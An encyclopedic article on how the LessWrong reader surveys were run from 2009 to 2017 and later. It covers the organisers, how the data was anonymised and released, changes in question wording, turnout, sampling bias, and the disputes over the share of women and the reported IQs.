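# How the LessWrong surveys were run, 2009 to 2017: organisers, data releases, critiques and uses

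## How Yvain ran the surveys and released the answers, 2009 to 2014

The LessWrong surveys were seven online questionnaires that volunteers ran between 2009 and 2017 for readers of LessWrong, a group blog and forum about reasoning. The organisers asked about age, country, politics and religion, and about topics often discussed on the site, such as the chance that we live in a computer simulation or the year machines might overtake human intelligence. They put most of the answers online as anonymised spreadsheets that anyone could download. LessWrong had close ties to the early discussion of risks from artificial intelligence, so the files also record what its readers expected on that subject from year to year.

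LessWrong opened in 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a blog where the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, had been posting. Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, known as the Sequences, became the new site's founding texts. Users vote on each other's posts and comments, and the votes add up to a public score called karma. Readers who never write anything, called lurkers, made up 46% of the people who took the 2012 survey.

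Scott Alexander, later the author of the blog Slate Star Codex, ran the first five surveys under his LessWrong name, Yvain. A user called ingres ran the last two. Yvain's aims were mostly descriptive. He told respondents in 2011 that he never intended to look at individual answers, and that he would load everything into SPSS, a statistics program, to find results such as whether men were more likely than women to be socialists. He also wanted to compare one year with another. There was no survey in 2010. In *2011 Less Wrong Census/Survey*, the post that opened the next one, Yvain said he was prompted by a comment that cited "the most recent survey I know of", because he realised that survey dated from May 2009.

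| Survey | Days open | Respondents | People withheld from the public file | Rows in the public file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | not stated | 166 | 12 | 154 or 166 |
| 2011 | 33 | 1090 | 160 | 930 |
| 2012 | 23 | 1195 | 117 | 1067 |
| 2013 | 40 | 1636 | 156 | 1480 |
| 2014 | 27 | 1503 | 73 | 1430 |

The row counts for 2011 and 2014, and the number withheld in 2013, were calculated by subtracting from the totals Yvain published. The 2009 figures are ambiguous. In *Survey Results*, the first results post, Yvain wrote that he had removed twelve people who wanted privacy, and then broke down the answers of "166 respondees" without saying whether the twelve were among them. They probably were, leaving 154 public rows, because his later totals included the people he withheld. But he mentions the removal before he gives the total, so 178 people may have answered. Counting the rows of the spreadsheet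 would show which is correct.

Yvain used the number of days each survey was open to judge whether the site was growing. He wrote in *2012 Survey Results* that only about five new people a day had answered in the final week, so ten more days would have brought the total to perhaps 1250. In 2013, 1506 people answered in the first 23 days, about a quarter more than in the same period a year earlier. For 2014, he estimated that another thirteen days at ten responses a day would have matched the 2013 total. He concluded in *2014 Survey Results* that there was no good evidence of a decline, or at most evidence of a very small one. That seems fair, though the 2014 survey took 27 days to reach the number of responses that the 2013 survey had reached in 23.

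### From draft to download

Yvain began a survey cycle by linking to a draft of the form, making readers promise not to fill it in yet, and asking for complaints. In 2012 he asked about unclear or offensive wording and invited bonus questions, provided that people sent the exact text with every answer choice. He made about twenty changes as a result. By the following year he was nearly satisfied with the form, and in *2013 Census/Survey* he allowed a week for minor changes. He still offered to add any question to an "Extra Credit" section unless it was illegal or horribly offensive.

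The software ruled out some questions that people wanted. Yvain built the surveys with Google's free form tool, which stored the answer to a tick-all-that-apply question as a single string, such as "fishing,boating,climbing". He could not get SPSS to split these strings, so he had to turn each option into its own yes-or-no question or leave it out. The surviving *SSC Survey* (2014) gives an idea of what respondents saw. It was a sister questionnaire for readers of Slate Star Codex, and Yvain described it as very closely related to that year's LessWrong survey. Its numbered parts start with basic demographics. The age box has an instruction to write the years and no other text, and the country question lists ten popular answers with a box for the rest. A warning at the top advises people to have a ruler and a scanner ready, because the last part involves measuring their fingers.

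Yvain usually announced that the survey would stay open for about a month, and he closed it when answers dried up. After the 2012 survey, one reader complained that he had put off the form and would have filled it in had he known that 26 November was the last day. Anyone who took the survey and said so in the comments could expect upvotes. Yvain promised his own in 2011, and by 2012 he was calling the custom an ancient tradition. The custom advertised the survey well, and a number of lurkers registered accounts just to write "I took it". The comments also formed a public list of participants in roughly the order they had answered, which mattered when Yvain came to release the data.

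Technical problems with the form affected what people answered. In 2012 several respondents could neither click nor copy the addresses of the outside personality and intelligence tests in the bonus sections. Some retyped the addresses by hand and others skipped the tests, which must partly explain why only 453 people reported scores on the personality test that year. Other people accidentally submitted the form halfway through.

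After the survey closed, Yvain cleaned and analysed the answers. He wrote in 2009 that he was no statistician and used SPSS because he got the software and training free. Free-text answers took him the most work. In 2009, people described how much of Overcoming Bias they had read, and he entered answers like "most of it" as 75% and "a bit" as 25%. He had asked for probabilities as percentages, but when someone wrote .01, he could not tell whether they meant 1% or 0.01%, and Excel was rounding everything to two decimal places. He admitted in *2011 Survey Results* that the averages could not accurately represent very small probabilities.

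Ozy, whom Yvain thanked in both 2013 and 2014, did much of the data processing and statistics. In 2013 Ozy correlated all the numerical answers with one another, about 800 pairs, and kept only the results significant at the 0.001 level, where chance alone should produce fewer than one false positive. Yvain disliked the method but published the results. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning at workshops, supplied a block of questions in 2012 and kept the analysis for itself. One question asked respondents to draw a random three-digit number, say whether the tallest redwood was taller or shorter than that many feet, and then estimate its height. It was meant to measure anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen.

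Yvain published the results post last. It contained many pages of counts and averages, with his remarks in between and a link to the data at the bottom. In 2012 he provided the data as both a plain text file and an Excel file, said he was exhausted, and asked readers to continue the analysis.

### Better questions or comparable ones

Every call for suggestions produced good ones that Yvain did not take. When a user proposed a better politics question in 2012, he replied that if he adopted it, nobody could say with confidence any longer that LessWrong had grown more liberal since the previous survey. He kept the old question, which had five labels, and added an alternative with a different list, a second alternative with a write-in answer, and a link to a separate political test. This kept the answers comparable across surveys but made the form longer. Some improvements that had neither drawback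 were still not made. A respondent in 2012 pointed out that the income question did not specify before or after tax, and another made the same complaint in the thread under *2013 Less Wrong Census/Survey*.

The 2014 survey showed how a change of wording could affect answers. Since 2011 the politics question had offered "Liberal", with the US Democratic Party and the UK Labour Party as examples, and "Socialist", with the Scandinavian countries as the example. Respondents objected from the start that Scandinavia has social democracy, not socialism. For 2014 Yvain changed "Socialist" to "Social Democratic" and kept the description underneath. In 2013, 35.5% had chosen "Liberal" and 30.7% "Socialist". In 2014, 27.7% chose "Liberal" and 38.9% "Social Democratic". The combined share for the two options barely changed, from 66.2% to 66.6%.

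Yvain thought that about eight points' worth of liberals had switched because they were readier to accept the new label than the old one. The surveys did not follow the same people from year to year, and only half of the 2014 respondents said they had taken an earlier one, so nobody observed any individual switching. Still, it is hard to think of another explanation for one figure falling by eight points while the other rose by eight. A plot of the separate labels over time would show a surge in social democracy that was almost certainly caused by the new wording.

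The order of questions was a second worry. In 2011 the form mentioned the year 2100, in a question about global catastrophes, before it asked for the year of the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and the future becomes very hard to predict. Respondents suspected that seeing 2100 first had anchored their answers. One reported reading about the problem in the comments and trying throughout the form to think of another year, but still typing 2100. Yvain changed the order after 104 people had answered. He later compared the answers from before and after the change with a t-test, a standard check on whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. He found no significant difference, and the difference that did appear was in the opposite direction from the one anchoring would produce.

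This is weaker evidence than it looks. The first 104 people were the quickest to respond, and probably regulars, so the two groups differed in more than the order of the questions. Many later respondents may have read the comments, where people were discussing 2100. A t-test also compares averages, and Yvain called the average for this question useless because a few people had entered enormous numbers. He did not say whether he had removed those answers before running the test. The test could easily have missed an effect of about ten years.

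He had noted where the change came so that anyone with the data could check for themselves. But he sorted the released file by age to hide when people had answered, so outsiders could no longer tell who had seen which version.

### Removing the traces

Each year Yvain asked people whether he could publish their answers, and he left out those who refused. In 2009 he also deleted a few people's karma scores at their request, then shuffled the rows so that nobody could infer that the first row belonged to the first person to write "I took it". In 2011 he sorted the rows by age for the same reason. In 2012 he deleted the timestamps and sorted the rows by the random number each person had drawn for the redwood question, which was part of CFAR's anchoring experiment. He deleted the timestamps again in 2013, but his note on the 2014 file does not mention them.

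The 2012 release is the best documented, and its arithmetic almost works:

- The form collected 1195 entries.
- Yvain deleted 9 duplicates, where someone had pressed "submit" twice, and 1 entry that had turned into strange symbols. That leaves 1185, which is also what the published counts for sex add up to.
- He deleted 117 people who had asked for privacy or had not answered the privacy question. That leaves 1068.
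- He reported 1067.

Yvain did not explain the missing row in the post, but it hardly matters for any result. The gap between 1185 and 1067 matters a little, because the published percentages include people whom the public file leaves out. Anyone who recalculates them from the file will get slightly different figures. Yvain counted anyone who skipped the privacy question as having refused. He also dropped a few questions that he had withdrawn while the survey was running, and he warned that the file was not his fully cleaned version.

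Yvain had to pay prize winners he could not identify. In 2013 each entrant chose a two-word passphrase, and Yvain announced that the winner's began with "eponymous" and waited for someone to supply the second word. He seems to have left the passphrases in that year's public file, which would have let anyone who downloaded it claim the $43. In 2014 entrants gave a public phrase and a private one, and he deleted the private ones before releasing the data.

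None of this dealt with the most obvious way to identify someone, which was to match their karma score to the one shown on the site. Each row held age, country and, for anyone who had entered it, an exact karma score. Before the 2012 survey, one user warned that karma alone could identify many people, and suggested rounding it or asking for a range. The same user had apparently demonstrated this by naming someone from the 2011 file, because another user replied that it was antisocial to expose a person's anonymous answers and that the right thing to do was message Yvain privately. Yvain's list of changes to the 2012 file doesn't mention rounding karma.

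Some respondents were easier to identify than others. Half of the 2012 respondents who gave a score had fewer than five points, which identifies nobody. The top quarter had more than 136, and an active user with several thousand points could be the only one with that score. Country alone could identify others, since Kenya, Pakistan and Iceland had one respondent each. A username does not always lead to a real name, but about 40% of respondents in 2012 either posted under their real name or said it was easy to find. The rest of the row might include income, IQ, number of partners and, in 2014, diagnoses of depression and other mental illnesses.

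Users proposed remedies, including a technique for asking embarrassing questions, known to statisticians as randomised response. Each person flips a coin, answers "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and answers honestly on tails. If a share *p* of people would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is 1/2 + *p*/2. The analyst can therefore estimate *p* by doubling the amount by which the observed share exceeds one half, while a single "yes" reveals little about the person who gave it. Yvain went on asking such questions directly, although he dropped one about illegal drugs after several people objected. In 2014 a user opposed a question about birth month, arguing that it would greatly reduce anonymity and reveal nothing useful. Yvain asked it anyway, and reported that the answers did not differ from chance.

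### What the record looks like: the questions about AI

In 2011 Yvain asked, "By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?" He told people to choose the year that gave "an even chance of the Singularity falling before or after", and to leave the box blank if they thought it would never happen. The median answer to the Singularity question was 2067 in 2009, 2080 in 2011, 2089 in 2013 and 2090 in 2014. Yvain also asked about it in 2012 but published no figure for that year.

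He relied on medians because extreme answers distorted the averages. The average in 2009 was the year 9899, which he blamed on one person who had entered 100,000. Even with just fifty answers, that entry would have raised the average by only about 2000 years, so others must have guessed high as well. In 2013 some people filled the box with nines, and he threw out every answer that had more than four digits or was in the past, which changed the median by one year.

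The instruction caused more difficulty than the outliers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a Singularity ever happens. On one reading, they should give the year by which the total chance reaches 50%, which is late in their range of possible dates. On another, they should assume that it does happen and give the midpoint of that range, the year by which the total chance has reached only 30%. The two years could be decades apart, and respondents in 2011 reported using different readings or giving up. Yvain seems to have revised the wording for 2012, since a respondent thanked him for it, so the later medians may be based on a slightly different question from the 2011 median.

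The median estimate for the Singularity probably moved from 2067 to 2080 partly because of new readers. A commenter who reanalysed the 2011 answers found that people with stronger ties to LessWrong, as measured by karma, time on the site and how much of the Sequences they had read, expected the Singularity sooner. The number of respondents had grown more than sixfold since 2009, and if the newcomers had weaker ties, the median would have moved later even if nobody had changed their mind.

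In the other question, Yvain asked which disaster was "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity" before 2100. The choices included "unfriendly AI", meaning an artificial intelligence whose goals are harmful to people. Of everyone who took the survey, including those who skipped the question, 16.5% chose it in 2011, 13.5% in 2012, 14.2% in 2013 and 16.2% in 2014. Among those who picked a disaster, the figures were 18.3%, 14.7%, 15.4% and 17.6%. In a true random sample of this size, chance alone could move such a figure by about two points either way, so little besides the 2012 dip needs explaining. An engineered pandemic came first every year, with between 17.8% and 23%.

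The question had no option for "none of these", so even someone who thought all the disasters very unlikely had to name the most likely one. The 16% figure is therefore not the respondents' estimate of the danger from AI. Most respondents were fairly hopeful. In each of these four years, the median respondent gave humanity at least an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without such a catastrophe.

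## The handover to ingres and the surveys of 2016 and 2017

Nobody ran a survey in 2015. By then, many regulars had left LessWrong for their own blogs, chat rooms, Tumblr and Facebook, and users called these scattered groups the diaspora. On 8 February 2016, a user named Elo invited questions for a new survey in *Lesswrong Survey* (2016), then announced the finished form on 30 March in *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016). ingres built the form and ran the survey, keeping most of Yvain's questions. Yvain promoted the new survey on his blog.

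In a comment the following year, a writer who was evidently the pseudonymous essayist gwern recalled meaning to take over the survey if Yvain stopped, but keeping quiet about it in the hope that Yvain would carry on. In February 2016, gwern suggested a question about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. ingres included questions on the basilisk.

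ingres had not set out to run a LessWrong survey at all. The project began as market research for FortForecast, a website that ingres was building for the same sort of reader. An acquaintance called Eliot, who was working on a relaunch of LessWrong, suggested turning it into the overdue survey. That is why the 2016 form asked so much about what people disliked on LessWrong and what they would want from a successor. Elo's announcement told readers that the FortForecast team was hosting the survey, and the form included an optional sign-up for the team's mailing list.

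The takeover left it unclear who held the copyright in the questions. ingres wanted to spare the next organiser that problem, and Yvain agreed to license his part under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a work on stated terms. ingres licensed the newer questions the same way and published the whole questionnaire as a machine-readable file.

### The Diaspora Survey of 2016

ingres called it the LessWrong Diaspora Survey, because its main purpose was to find out where everyone had gone. Of the 1950 people who answered the question about which communities they were active in, 832 ticked Yvain's blog, Slate Star Codex. Only 353 ticked LessWrong, barely more than the 350 who ticked the rationalist part of Tumblr. ingres had also planted a decoy in the list to catch people who tick every box, and four people chose it.

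The survey ran from 24 March to 1 May. ingres reported 3083 respondents in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) and noted elsewhere that this was more than twice the 2014 figure, which suggested that the community had migrated rather than shrunk. But the 2016 total includes people who gave up partway, whose answers the new software kept, while the Google form used in 2014 recorded only people who pressed "submit".

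The number who finished is closer to half. ingres later put it at "over 1600", but the published timings give a more precise estimate. Respondents spent a total of 2849.8 hours, at an average of 102.14 minutes each, which implies 1674 people (2849.8 × 60 / 102.14). Assuming that only finished surveys had a recorded time, which fits ingres's figure well, completed responses rose by about 11% from 1503 in 2014. This increase still counts against the idea of a collapse, but it is far short of doubling.

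The median respondent took about 40 minutes. The average was much higher because the software measured the time from opening the form to submitting it, and some people left it open for hours or days. When the survey opened, ingres had posted a chart of the 2014 data in which the number of answers fell towards the end of the form, and the 2016 data showed a similar decline. About 2420 people gave their sex in 2016, about 2060 said how they used LessWrong, and about 1650 said whether they would consider rejoining it.

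ingres collected complaints for whoever ran the next survey. One was the old complaint about income before or after tax. Another concerned blanks, since an empty box on the Singularity question could mean "never" or simply that someone had skipped it. ingres recommended that a missing answer should never count as an opinion.

### Leaving Google Forms

In *HOWTO* (2017), a post-mortem of the following year's survey, ingres explained the change from Google Forms to LimeSurvey. ingres had no Google account that seemed suitable and thought Google Forms did too little to prevent badly formatted answers. The larger objection was privacy, because the survey asked many personal questions and ingres doubted that most people wanted Google to have definitive answers to them. A web form with a database behind it seemed simple enough to host independently, and LimeSurvey, which people can install on their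 own server, was the only serious option ingres found. ingres later thought it would have been better to write something new, but the survey was already very late.

One commenter replied that respondents had already given Google the same sort of information in earlier years, so another year hardly mattered. That is reasonable for people who had taken the earlier surveys, but it does not apply to new respondents. Hosting the survey independently also created extra work for ingres, who wrote a replacement for LimeSurvey's report generator because it did not fully function. The analysis came to more than four thousand lines of Python, and writing the report tool took most of the time between the survey and the results.

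### Corrections to the 2016 release

ingres had published a first set of results by 2 May, the day after the survey closed. It had no averages for numerical questions such as age, and it counted blanks as answers. The sex question came out as 66% male, 12% female and 22% unknown. A reader pointed out that nobody could easily see the real ratio from this, which was about 85 to 15. ingres worked on a new report that evening and posted it in two versions, one with blank answers and one without.

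Other readers found more errors. One file gave a group of respondents an average age of 2.4. Another showed no respondents willing to genetically modify a child for improvement, although the reader who reported this remembered answering yes. ingres fixed several files and posted versions that left out 13 responses or excluded impossible answers.

The blanks also affected the written analysis. ingres reported that the share of students had dropped 5.4 points since 2014, to 31.4%, and suggested that many respondents had finished studying or that the newcomers were not students. But 31.4% is 968 students divided by all 3083 rows, including several hundred people who left before giving any demographic information. Dividing by the roughly 2420 people who answered the question about sex gives 40%, which is higher than the 36.8% of 2014. The 2016 question also seems to have let people tick more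 than one occupation, so the two years are not strictly comparable, and these figures are not good evidence that the share of students fell.

A smaller error concerned the share of women, which had risen since 2014. To see whether the diaspora explained the rise, ingres looked separately at people active on LessWrong or at its meetups. The first draft divided the 66 women in that group by the 425 men, which gives 15.5%. Dividing by everyone in the group gives the corrected figure, 13.4%.

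The public file included only people who had opted in. The announcement promised to scramble the order of the rows, remove dates and internet addresses, and leave out questions marked private. A commenter under the analysis used a copy labelled "public release 3", so ingres issued the file at least three times. The commenter was checking a claim that every transgender respondent was bisexual, and found 14 who had answered "homosexual". ingres also linked to mental-health charts, including a set that an anonymous contributor made from the full data. Either ingres ran the contributor's code, or someone else saw answers that people had kept out of the public file.

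The file was awkward to use. One reader could not tell which question the column "EndOfWorkConcerns[3]" belonged to, and asked for a table matching columns to questions. Years later a user called Screwtape, who had revived the surveys, found that the probability questions in the 2016 data had numbers but no labels. To compare them with other years, he assumed they were in the same order as in earlier surveys.

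### Why the 2017 survey failed

ingres asked for new questions in April 2017 and opened the survey on 13 September, planning to close it on 15 October. Its main subject was LessWrong 2.0, a project to rebuild the site. It had about 150 questions, including a section on AI progress copied from an outside study. Around 5 October, a user who wanted to share it with Russian readers found that it had already closed. ingres published *HOWTO* three days later, took most of the blame, and gave four causes.

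The first was the name, from which ingres had dropped the word "Diaspora" because this survey was about reviving the site. When ingres then interviewed people who had not taken the survey, some said it was not meant for them because they had no connection with LessWrong, even though they had read the Sequences and were in a Slate Star Codex chat room.

The survey software, LimeSurvey, caused repeated trouble. The form was slow to load, and one respondent lost the session by pressing Enter after typing a country name. The man who hosted the server had rescued the 2016 survey more than once, but now both he and ingres were busy. Then ingres woke up to find that most visitors were seeing a message that their responses could not be saved. The message was false, and was meant for people with faulty cookies, the small files a browser keeps for a website. ingres shut the survey down.

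Promotion of the 2017 survey had also been poor. In 2016 Yvain, Ozy and others had posted the link on their blogs, often without being asked. In 2017 they did not, and the survey never reached LessWrong's main section. Many of the people ingres interviewed had not heard of the survey.

The most common complaint in those interviews was the survey's length. ingres had put all the questions on a single page, so people could see at once how long it was. ingres didn't want to cut questions, and proposed breaking the survey into parts that people could take separately.

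These causes probably did not matter equally. The false error message came late. ingres had mentioned nearly 200 responses by 15 September, two days after opening, so about two thirds of the final total had arrived before most of the trouble. Closing ten days early can't have lost many responses either, since Screwtape reported in *2022 Survey Results* that 172 of that survey's 186 responses came in the first week. The single page probably doesn't explain most of the drop, because Yvain had used one too and got 1503 responses in 2014. The remaining causes are the name and the lack of promotion, which would both have kept away people who no longer visited LessWrong.

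Several commenters thought ingres was taking too much blame. One, who had taken the survey, was not surprised by the low turnout and did not see it as a personal failure on ingres's part. Another wrote that the community and the site's place in it had changed so much that the survey was no longer worth as much effort as before. gwern also doubted whether it was still worth taking over, because its respondents might overlap little with those of 2009.

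The community had already scattered by spring 2016, when more than 1600 people finished the survey, so dispersal alone does not explain why turnout fell when it did. But dispersal did make turnout depend on links from elsewhere, and there were few of these in 2017. The 2017 total is close to the 353 people who said in 2016 that they were active on LessWrong itself. That is roughly the number one would expect if the survey had hardly reached beyond the site, though nobody has shown that they were the same people.

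ingres counted about 300 completed responses in 2017, down 81% from about 1600 in 2016. The often-listed 2016 total of 3083 includes people who gave up, so comparing it with the 2017 figure overstates the fall as 90%. Later lists of turnout, including Screwtape's, put 3083 and "about 300" one after the other with no note that only the second is limited to completed responses.

ingres saw three ways forward: analyse the 300 responses, retype the survey into Google Forms, or repair LimeSurvey and try again on another server. Volunteers offered hosting, design work and data entry, but LimeSurvey did not properly separate editing the form from reading the answers. ingres could not share the work without exposing people's private responses, which was an unfortunate result of software chosen for privacy. Most commenters who gave an opinion advised stopping there, and one added that 300 responses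 were better than none.

The 2017 results seem never to have been published. LessWrong's *Surveys*, the site's index of survey posts, lists the 2017 questionnaire and the post-mortem but no results. In 2025 Screwtape still gave the turnout as "About 300" and said the years between 2016 and 2022 were missing from his comparisons. A private copy may exist, but it may have gaps, because one person who took the survey over two sessions found that the exported copy lacked the long written answers.

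### The surveys since 2017

Yvain had meanwhile built up a much larger survey for his own blog, which later became Astral Codex Ten. He first ran it in 2014, and in 2017 it drew 5500 responses. On LessWrong, a user called B Jacobs ran a small survey in 2020, and Screwtape took up the old format in 2022.

| Year | LessWrong survey | Survey of Yvain's blog readers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1503 | 649 |
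| 2016 | about 1670 completed, 3083 with partial responses | – |
| 2017 | about 300 completed | 5500 |
| 2020 | 61 | 8043 |
| 2022 | 186 | 7341 |
| 2023 | 558 | – |
| 2024 | 279 | 5982 |
| 2025 | no figure published | 5975 |

In 2023 Screwtape tested how much promotion mattered by advertising the survey in different places on different days and tracking the daily number of responses. Two podcasts mentioned it on 11 December, and the jump that followed was larger than the one from a banner on LessWrong's front page on 28 December, though the banner's effect lasted longer. No other advertisement had a visible effect. Screwtape noted that because the podcasts went first, they could have drawn people who would otherwise have responded to the banner. Respondents' answers also suggest the podcasts were less important. Asked where they had found the link, 413 people said LessWrong, 91 said the chat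 service Discord, and only 16 named The Bayesian Conspiracy, one of the two podcasts. Some of the Discord users may have been podcast listeners.

Screwtape promoted the 2024 survey less, and turnout halved to 279. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* reported more than twenty times as many respondents. In *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025), Screwtape budgeted 95 questions for the next LessWrong survey, although an experienced survey-runner had advised him that 70 was about the limit. He also again considered asking about the diaspora. The survey opened on 7 December 2025 and has since closed, but by mid-2026 LessWrong's index still listed no results for it.

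## Who answered, and how far they represented LessWrong

The LessWrong surveys were open to self-selection bias, because people who volunteer for a long questionnaire may differ from those who ignore it. Yvain had no list of readers from which to draw a random sample, so he could only estimate who was missing.

In *2012 Survey Results*, Yvain made his most serious attempt to judge how well respondents represented LessWrong. About 600 of that year's respondents had ever posted or commented. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user, had counted 1390 accounts with at least ten comments, so the owners of some 800 accounts had either left the site or not answered. Nobody knows how many had left. Some of the missing people were certainly still involved, because Yvain had friends close to the community who first heard of the survey from him. One mostly used the site's chat channel and another mostly went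 to meetups. Poor publicity can't fully explain why the chat user hadn't heard of it, since a reader replied that the channel had displayed a link throughout the survey.

Yvain also split the 2012 respondents into about 500 who had taken the 2011 survey, 400 who had been around in 2011 but hadn't taken it, and 300 newcomers. Of the 900 who had been around in 2011, 500 (56%) had taken that year's survey. If 56% of all readers took it, its 1090 respondents came from a readership of roughly 1960. The real number was probably higher, because people who take one survey are more likely to take the next, and people who never take surveys aren't counted.

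About 75% of the 2012 respondents who had posted in Main, the site's most prominent section, had also taken the 2011 survey, while about 75% of lurkers had not. The two surveys therefore reached many of the same regulars but mostly different lurkers.

In 2011 Yvain had been more confident. He wrote in *2011 Survey Results* that the sample had grown more than sixfold since 2009 while most results had moved by only one or two percentage points, and he took this as support for reading them as "prevailing rationalist opinion". Of the eleven average probabilities he published in both years, eight moved by less than two points. This is good evidence that the 2009 results, which came from 166 people, were not due to chance. But it doesn't show that either sample resembled the people who didn't take the survey. If the same sort of reader volunteers each time, each survey will have the same bias,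 and a larger sample won't remove it.

### Closer ties, different beliefs

The commenter who found that people with closer ties to LessWrong expected the Singularity sooner also compared many other answers. The analysis covered 822 respondents to the 2011 survey who answered at least one probability question in percentages. The commenter averaged karma, time on the site and reading of the Sequences into one score, and reported only differences that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

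People with closer ties more often named unfriendly AI as the most likely global catastrophe, and they gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100 without one. They also believed more in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. They did not differ from others in age or gender. They were more often libertarian, but only because they had been around longer. The commenter guessed that the longtime readers had come from Overcoming Bias, which leaned libertarian.

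Respondents with closer ties gave cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) a lower chance of working, yet were more likely to have signed up or to be considering it. The average estimate was 21% among the 36 people who had signed up or were finishing the paperwork, 27% among those still considering it, and 14% among those who had decided against it. Commenters suggested that regulars had read more about cryonics, or were more willing to try something unlikely to work.

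Because of these differences, the published totals depend on the share of respondents who are lurkers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25% of active users and 10% of lurkers name AI as the top danger. A sample that is half lurkers will give 17.5%, and one that is a third lurkers will give 20%, even if nobody has changed their mind. The commenter reported which differences were statistically significant but not how large most of them were, so readers can't adjust the real totals for the share of lurkers from the comment alone.

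Comparisons between 2012 and 2014 are safer, because the share of lurkers rose only from 46% to 50%. The average probability respondents gave to many-worlds fell from 51.6% to 47.6%. Even if lurkers had given answers 20 points lower than everyone else, their larger share would account for less than one point of that fall.

### The share of women

| Year | What the question asked | Women | Published share | Share of those answering male or female |
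|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | gender | 5 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2011 | gender | 92 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| 2012 | sex | 120 | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| 2013 | sex | 161 | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| 2014 | sex | 179 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| 2016 | sex at birth | 393 | 16.2% | 16.3% |

The last column was calculated from the published counts. Yvain mostly divided by everyone in the sample, while ingres divided by those who answered the question. The choice makes little difference before 2016, but dividing the 393 women in 2016 by all 3083 rows would give 12.7% and hide most of the rise. The 2009 figure comes from just five women, so Yvain's remark that their share had tripled by 2011 was only roughly right.

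The gender question changed after 2011, when 19 people gave some other answer or objected to it. Yvain listed replacing "gender" with "sex" among his changes, to avoid complaints and philosophising. Someone warned that readers would philosophise him "into a pulp" if he asked only about sex and then announced that there were more women. Another user said that asking both would add almost no information because the answers were so highly correlated. Yvain asked both from 2012. In the comments on *2013 Census/Survey*, a user proposed "Male" and "Female" for sex and "Man" and "Woman" for gender, since the 2012 results had listed men and women under sex.

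The user who expected little new information was right about the total share of women. Women made up 10.2% of respondents in 2012, 9.8% in 2013, 11.6% in 2014 and 16.0% in 2016, counting transgender women and leaving out people who were born female but identify otherwise. These figures are all within half a point of those for sex because the two groups were about the same size. The second question still mattered to people the first had misdescribed, such as a genderqueer respondent in 2011 who did not want to be counted as either a man or a woman.

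The jump between 2014 and 2016 is too large to be chance, but the 2016 survey was aimed at the diaspora. The share was 13.4% among the 491 people active on the site or at its meetups, a group ingres had looked at separately in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, and 17.0% among everyone else. On these numbers, about two thirds of the rise since 2014 came from the wider audience, and the remaining 1.4 points could easily be chance.

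The comparison is not quite fair, because half of the 2014 respondents were lurkers, while ingres's group consisted of people who called themselves active. Active users may have included a smaller share of women than lurkers did. A commenter on the 2012 results found that 7.4% of the 107 respondents with at least 1000 karma were women, against 10.1% overall, though the 7.4% was only eight people. If active users were also more heavily male in 2014, the site may have gained more women by 2016 than the comparison suggests.

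Members disagreed about what the ratio meant. In July 2009 the user Alicorn published *Sayeth the Girl*, which linked to the first survey's results and asked people to stop writing posts and comments that casually objectified women. In arguments over such comments, one user claimed that only Alicorn had complained. Another, who was not a woman, answered that many people had objected and that the issue might have driven him away too. The reply was that the others were bothered only because Alicorn was, and that Alicorn might not be typical enough of women to show what would scare other women off.

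*Of Gender and Rationality*, another LessWrong post, set out two possible explanations for the site's shortage of women. One was that the men were doing something irrational and annoying that drove women off, in which case the remedy was to ask trusted female members what it was. The other was that the site had the right amount of argument, or even too little, and female newcomers left because they disliked it. Other users thought that fewer women arrived in the first place, and pointed to similar ratios in university computer science departments. The later *LW Women* series collected women's own accounts. Its first post gave examples of life as a "smart/geeky female", mostly from outside LessWrong, because its compiler suspected that many men had never heard specific ones.

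The surveys could not settle this, since they missed any woman who had tried the site and left. Yvain reported in 2012 that women had been in the community for 21 months on average and men for 39, and was surprised that the difference was not significant in a t-test. But the men's average can't have been 39, because the average for everyone was 26.7 months and 89% of the sample was male. If the figure for women is right, the men's average was about 27. A gap of six months would normally be significant in a sample of that size, so women do seem to have been newer on average. This could be because more were arriving or because they left sooner, and the two explanations call for different remedies.

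### The IQ dispute

The average IQ drew more ridicule than any other result. Respondents' self-reported IQs averaged 146 in 2009, 140 in 2011, 139 in 2012, and 138 in both 2013 and 2014. IQ tests are scaled so that the population averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so only about one person in 200 has an IQ of 138 or more.

Readers immediately objected to the IQs reported in 2009. They pointed out that most tests are unreliable above 140, and that some use a standard deviation of 24. On such a test, that year's median of 141.5 would equal about 126 on the usual scale. One commenter thought that someone giving a false IQ on LessWrong would be only a little more surprising than a bodybuilder lying on a forum about how much he could lift.

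Most respondents left the IQ question blank. In 2012, 382 of 1195 people gave an IQ, and the proportion was again just under a third in 2013 and 2014. One commenter suggested that people with lower scores were more likely to skip the question. Another checked this among respondents who had reported a score on the SAT or ACT, the American university entrance tests, and found that those who gave an IQ had about the same test scores as those who did not. This is some evidence against the suggestion, but the check leaves out people who reported no scores at all, and they are the most likely to have withheld a low one.

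Yvain added the SAT and ACT questions in 2012 to answer the critics. He also asked people to take a free online IQ test, and 378 did. He converted the average SAT score to an IQ of 144 and the average ACT score to 143. The online test gave an average of 126. Yvain trusted the online test least, because it correlated poorly with the other measures and people had complained that it behaved oddly. He concluded that the true average was in the 130s.

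Commenters found problems with both sides of this comparison. The SAT conversion was valid only for people who had taken the test before its scoring changed in the mid-1990s. One commenter calculated that, on the 2012 scale, a score of about 1490 corresponds to an IQ of 128. Another found that only 121 people in the public file had both reported an IQ and taken the online test, and that the two numbers had a correlation of just 0.2. Ten lurkers reported an IQ of exactly 150, while one reported 149 and two reported 151, which suggests that many people were rounding or half remembering their scores.

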